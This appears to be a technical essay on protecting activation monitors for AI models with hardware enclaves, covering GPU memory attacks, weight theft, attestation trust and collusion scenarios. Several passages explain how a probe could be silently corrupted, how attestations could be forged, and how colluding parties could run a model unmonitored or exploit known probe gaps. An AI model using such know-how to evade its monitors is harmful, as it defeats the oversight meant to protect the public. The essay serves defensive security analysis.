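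| Study | Affected hardware | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000 | Without the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach | An ordinary program gains higher privileges |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Access to other users' GPU memory, then full control of the host |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A6000 | ECC on | GPU crashes, and an ordinary program gains higher privileges |
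| *GPUThor* | A4000, A4500 and A5000 | ECC off | Far more memory errors than earlier attacks caused, including some that ECC could not repair |

*GPUBreach* describes an attack that extracted cryptographic keys and language-model weights from the GPU's memory, and altered a program so that the accuracy of machine-learning models fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The attack can end with full control of the host, so a tenant on such a machine can become an intruder. ECC would have stopped this attack, but two cloud providers offered the affected type of GPU with ECC switched off by default. ECC slows the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory.

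*GPUThor* shows that switching ECC on is not enough. On the A6000, the attack caused about one error an hour that ECC could detect but not repair. Each of these errors makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. If the attacker could start again after every reset, the GPU might be out of service up to a quarter of the time. A monitor on that GPU would stop along with the model, so these crashes would interrupt the service without giving anyone an unmonitored answer.

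Silent corruption would be worse. If a tenant flipped the sign bit of the toy probe's first weight, turning 0.8 into −0.8, the token that originally scored 0.60 would score 0.06. The attestation would still show the approved probe, because the hardware took the measurement at launch. No one has demonstrated this on an activation probe, and corrupting one chosen bit is harder than causing errors somewhere in memory. But the probe is small enough that the enclave could recompute the hash of its parameters every few seconds and stop if the hash changed.

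None of these attacks was on a GPU running with NVIDIA's enclave protection. The H100 and B200 also use a different type of memory, HBM, and *GPUBreach* reports no known successful attack on it. However, the paper notes that NVIDIA's notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly vulnerable, and the paper marks the effect of GPU confidential computing as "Unknown". Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs they tested vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. The danger to a monitor on a current data-centre GPU is therefore plausible but unproven.

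Large models mostly avoid the problem because they fill whole GPUs, leaving no room for another tenant. Smaller models are more exposed, since providers often divide a GPU among several customers to save money. An agent that can run its own GPU programs should also count as a tenant, and those programs should run on a different machine from the model. Otherwise, someone who hijacks the agent through a web page might be able to attack the model's GPU.

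### Stolen weights

A thief who has the decrypted weights can run the model on other servers, where nothing forces it to run with a probe. The original probe and its enclave cover none of those runs and cannot stop them.

The defence therefore has to prevent the theft, by keeping the weights encrypted wherever they are stored and releasing the key only to attested enclaves. It has to cover every copy, including those on training machines, in backups and with outside testers, because a thief will choose the least protected one. If a company encrypts the weights on its public servers but leaves them readable on a research cluster, a thief can still steal them from the cluster.

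The size of the weights also helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, while a server that generates 4,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out only 16 kilobytes a second. If a separate network device limited all outgoing traffic to that rate, copying the weights through it would take about two years. Even a limit ten times as high would leave more than two months to notice the theft. The device has to be outside the intruder's control, and images or large files would need a higher limit.

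Theft can also weaken the monitor on the original service. If the thief publishes the weights, hostile users can train their own probes on the real model and practise against them, as the attackers did when they evaded an ordinary probe 93% of the time. Replacing the probe may not help much, because a new one trained on similar examples would probably learn similar weights. A watermark with a new key might restore some of the original service's protection, since the stolen copy wouldn't contain the new signal. The thief's copy would still run without a monitor.

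## Whom each arrangement still requires you to trust

All these defences rely on somebody's honesty. Residual trust is what an outsider must still take on someone's word after checking every attestation. Key release protects the weights only if whoever runs the key broker approves the right measurements, and a test of the probe is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it.

An arrangement requires you to trust a party if no check outside that party's control would reveal its dishonesty. If an administrator at a cloud company raises the probe's threshold before starting the enclave, the broker withholds the key, so nobody has to trust the administrator about the threshold. But if the probe's author deliberately left sabotage out of the training examples, every signature is still valid, so outsiders have to trust the author unless someone else tests the probe on sabotage.

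The test treats a party that gives in to pressure like one that wants to cheat, because a chip vendor that signs a false certificate under a secret court order does the same damage as one that signs it for a bribe. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the American Civil Liberties Union lists hacking, political pressure and legal compulsion among the reasons not to rely on Meta's technical promises about WhatsApp.

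### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a developer runs its model in its own enclaves and no outsider verifies anything. Meta's Incognito Chat comes close. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Meta announced it on 13 May 2026 as a way for WhatsApp users to talk to its AI inside an enclave, where Meta can't read the conversation. The user's app checks the attestation, but Meta supplies the app. Landau, in *Web-based cryptography is always snake oil*, argues that encryption can't protect people from the party that distributes it, because that party can send them a different version. He probably goes too far in applying this to WhatsApp, since independent researchers can inspect an app that is on millions of phones. They can't do that if the only verifier is a program in the developer's own data centre.

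A developer can also put its model on another company's cloud and verify the machines itself. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one way to do this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released as a developer preview. It is a form of key release in which the model's builder sets the conditions and can withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the process on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public test suite gives less assurance, because its 91 checks use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's signatures. The standard protects the developer from the cloud company, so it doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the developer.

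A regulator or an independent auditor could take over as verifier and hold the decryption keys, so the developer could no longer approve a weaker monitor on its own. Rival parties, such as two states with an AI treaty, could share purpose-built hardware that each has inspected. Neither arrangement appears to exist for an activation monitor.

In the table below, "unchecked" means that the party could weaken the monitor while everyone else's checks still passed. "Partly checked" means that others would notice some ways of doing so. The entries for rival parties describe one rival from the other's point of view, and the rest are written from the point of view of a member of the public. All entries assume that no unencrypted copy of the weights exists outside the enclaves.

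| Arrangement | Chip vendor | Code auditor | Probe author | Verifier | Site owner | Recipient of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own enclaves | Unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Developer, unchecked |
| Another company's cloud, developer verifies | Unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Developer, unchecked | Cloud company, partly checked | Developer, unchecked |
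| Another company's cloud, regulator verifies and holds the keys | Unchecked | Regulator, unchecked | Developer, partly checked | Regulator, unchecked | Cloud company, partly checked | Regulator and developer, partly checked |
| Rival parties with purpose-built hardware | Several makers, partly checked | Each rival, no trust needed | Both rivals, partly checked | Each rival, no trust needed | The other rival, partly checked | Each rival, no trust needed |

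Moving the model to a cloud company changes only the site owner's entry. Attestation would reveal most changes to the software but not a physical attack like TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports another such attack, which lets an attacker forge Intel attestations after brief physical access, using equipment that costs less than $200.

A regulator reduces how much the public must trust the developer, because it can test the developer's probe and see when the developer ignores an alert. But the public can't see whether the regulator does its job. If it approves a weak monitor, the attestations look as good as before. A public log of attestations and approved measurements would let others repeat part of the regulator's work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that hardware mechanisms don't create institutional accountability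 by themselves, and proposes an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Such a body could verify attestations and receive alerts, but the public would then have to trust it.

### The vendor's root key

The chip vendor is unchecked wherever the monitor runs on commercial chips. In simplified form, two signatures connect the vendor to an attestation:

certificate = Sign(vendor's root key, chip's public key)

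report = Sign(chip's private key, measurement and random number)

The verifier checks the certificate with the vendor's public key and the report with the chip's public key. Both checks can pass without a real chip, because someone who controls the vendor's root key can create a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and sign a report with whatever measurement the verifier expects. Gloria Z therefore considers the vendor's custody of its keys as important as anything else in the design.

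Controlling the root key is more dangerous than stealing one chip's attestation key, because whoever controls it can certify a nonexistent processor for each enclave. A list of processors that inspectors have seen in the racks would expose these fakes, but it would not expose a second key that the vendor certified under a real processor's name. If every certificate had to appear in a public log, anyone checking the log could spot two certificates for one processor. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for websites' certificates.

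The vendor also decides which flawed machines still count as trustworthy. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022, vulnerable platforms kept a trusted attestation status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A verifier that relied on the status alone would have accepted those machines, even if everyone involved was honest.

### Whether trust has only moved

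Critics argue that enclaves move trust without removing it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) set out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's doubts about using enclaves in messaging apps. End-to-end encryption helps guarantee mathematically that the company running an app can't read the messages. AI features that run on the company's servers blur this guarantee, and Portnoy and Klosowski question whether enclaves solve the problem. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

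The ACLU objects that Meta's attestations depend on AMD and NVIDIA, so they fail if someone can coerce or trick either company into leaking its signing keys. Even Gloria Z, who favours enclaves, writes that without auditability they have "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

A frontier model that needs a data centre can't run on the user's device, so the realistic alternative to an enclave is to trust every operator. Schneier describes enclaves as separating who runs a chip from who secures it. A few vendors may be easier to check than many operators. Suppose 200 companies operate a model on chips from three vendors, and each operator and vendor has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. If one unmonitored copy is enough to cause harm, relying on the operators fails with a probability of 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, while relying on the vendors fails with a probability of 1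 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. A vendor is a more attractive target for bribery or coercion, because it can defeat the monitor wherever its chips run. But each vendor would need about a 49% chance of being dishonest for the two risks to be equal.

This reply assumes that outsiders can inspect the vendors and that enclaves remove the need to trust the operators. Neither is true of current hardware. Gloria Z calls the design, supply chain and manufacture of chips opaque, and thinks hardware auditability is the biggest problem for enclaves in AI governance. Operators can also attack their own chips, although this takes more effort than editing a settings file. The reply would be much stronger for hardware that outsiders can inspect and that resists tampering by its owner.

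### Open designs and reproducible builds

Open chip designs let outsiders look for deliberate weaknesses. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks the first code it loads. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If 1% of the chips had an altered circuit, 300 scans would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, that chance would be 97%. An open design also doesn't remove the need to trust the vendor with the root key, since a vendor with a flawless public design can still certify a false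 key.

Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust the code auditor. Anyone who builds the program from the same source code and tools gets an identical copy, so others can compute the expected measurement and repeat the audit. Developers achieve this by specifying the exact version of every library and tool. Reproducible builds already work for some software. For example, Help Net Security reports OPAQUE's claim that two independent builds of its development kit matched across 5,948 files. But full reproducibility is unusual, and Gloria Z expects it to be especially hard for inference software, which is complex and often secret.

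A common substitute is to have a service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a statement about its origin, but then you must also trust that service. Microsoft owns GitHub, so if the model runs on Microsoft's cloud, the same company vouches for the program and owns the site.

When the ACLU wrote about WhatsApp, Meta had promised to give unspecified researchers the compiled programs, but the source code for only some components. The ACLU objects that nobody can assess the whole system from a few of its parts. Even the complete source code of an activation monitor wouldn't show whether the probe detects anything.

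### Keys in several hands

Splitting the weights key among several parties prevents any one of them from releasing it alone. The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require two holders out of three, a program hides the secret s in a straight line with a random slope a:

f(x) = s + ax

The three holders receive f(1), f(2) and f(3), where f(x) = s + ax and s is the secret key. If s = 7 and a = 4, their shares are 11, 15 and 19. The holders of 11 and 15 can together work out that the slope is 4 and the key is 11 − 4 = 7. Someone with only the 11 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some slope. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime. The program that creates the shares has access to the whole key, so it should run in an enclave and then erase the key.

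If each holder has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single holder. The arrangement protects against dishonest holders but not against a false attestation. If all three check a report from the same vendor, they may all accept the same forged report and hand over their shares.

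Limiting the vendor's power would require another source of identity for the chip. Gloria Z suggests adding more keys. For example, an inspector could install a second key after manufacture, and verifiers could reject any report that lacked both signatures. She also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny random differences between chips, so the vendor doesn't have to generate it. Someone would still have to record which public key belongs to which chip. For now, attestations from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips depend on the vendors' own certificates.

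### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine several of these remedies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the system for states that want to verify each other's AI work without revealing secrets. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which has an open design and checks data going to and from the chip. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys, including the one that signs reports, and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

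The guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip and can come from a different manufacturer, so trusting its signature doesn't require trusting the AI chip's vendor. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. All three would run the same instructions and vote on the result, so the other two could outvote one that falsified its output.

Parties chosen in advance, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, would have to approve changes to the rules. This resembles a jointly signed monitoring plan, but the hardware could enforce it by blocking a chip that missed its regular update. You would then have to trust the quorum, because if any three of five states can change the rules, three could agree to exempt their own chips.

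A simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering may be enough to verify past use if inspectors can visit. A monitor that has to block harmful runs needs an enclosure that responds to tampering at once, because an owner might not mind getting caught afterwards.

Giving the guarantee processor access to the activations would be difficult. Petrie and Aarne consider a plug-in device that reads the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's enclave protection blocks third-party devices from doing this, and a sophisticated owner might be able to feed the device false data. They also propose building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects a server to others. It could then read activations that pass between servers, but a probe may need a layer whose activations never leave the server. Building the processor into the AI chip would give it better access but would require the vendor's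 help.

Most of flexHEG was only a proposal when Petrie and Aarne described it in 2025, though they mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. Four tamper-responding devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. However, these devices protect cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to release far more heat. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would replace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding the components to existing chips would be faster, but an owner could more easily separate them from the chips.

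### Two cases of collusion

So far, the test has supposed one dishonest party at a time, but two parties can sometimes do together what neither could do alone.

A cloud company and a dishonest chip vendor could together run a protected model without its monitor, even if a regulator holds the weights key. The company has the encrypted weights but no key. The vendor could obtain the key with a forged report, but it doesn't have the weights. The company requests the key from an ordinary server and passes the regulator's random number to the vendor. The vendor makes up a processor, certifies a signing key for it, and uses that key to sign a report with the approved measurement. The regulator finds nothing wrong and sends the weights key, so the company can decrypt the model and run it without the monitor. The regulator's records list one more approved enclave. An inspector who counted the machines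 might find one fewer than the records list, unless the vendor had used the identity of a real processor.

The GPU's signature wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the company could present a genuine report from another GPU, as the TEE.fail researchers did. The vendor's main reason to refuse is the damage to its business if anyone found out. A vendor that runs its own cloud doesn't need another company's cooperation. Apple is in this position because its Private Cloud Compute, which *Trustworthy privacy for AI* compares with Meta's system, runs on Apple's own chips.

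A developer and a cloud company that want to sell a favoured customer unmonitored access can collude without forging anything. If the developer is the verifier, it can approve the measurement of a program without the probe, and the hardware will report that program accurately. If a regulator is the verifier, the developer can give the cloud company an unencrypted copy of the weights left over from training. The cloud company can then run that copy on machines that never contact the regulator, and the regulator would have to search for unmonitored copies to find it.

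The developer and the cloud company could even leave the approved monitor in place and tell the customer which kinds of request the probe misses. Coverage and integrity would stay at 1, but recall for this customer could be close to 0. The regulator would have to find the gap with its own tests. This is probably the more likely of the two kinds of collusion, because the developer and the cloud company already have a contract and neither needs a vendor's root key.

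### When two checks have one owner

Roles in the table can fail together when the same organisation holds them. A developer that verifies its own model on someone else's cloud also audits the code, writes the probe and receives the alerts. Even if a separate department handles each role, one decision by their common management can defeat all four checks. A regulator that both audits the code and verifies the attestations has a similar weakness, because corrupt leadership could approve a faulty program and then accept its measurement.

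Suppose two checks have separate owners, each with an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance that both checks fail is 0.05², or 0.25%. If one owner controls both checks and would corrupt either both or neither, that chance is 5%, the same as for a single check. Likewise, if one company controls two of the three shares of a weights key, the risk of a leak rises from 0.7% back to 5%.

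Separate companies can also face the same pressure. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California, so one government could pressure all three. If there is a 2% chance that a government compels the owners of both checks, the probability that both fail rises from 0.25% to about 2.2%.

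An outsider can therefore replace each role in the table with the name of the organization that fills it, then look for the smallest group that could run the model unmonitored without anyone else noticing. If the developer is the verifier, that group is the developer alone, whoever owns the machines. If a regulator is the verifier, one company may still be enough, either a cloud company that can attack its own chips or a developer with an unencrypted copy of the model and some unlisted GPUs. If the chips resisted their owner and no such copy existed, at least two organizations would have to collude, such as the cloud company and the regulator.
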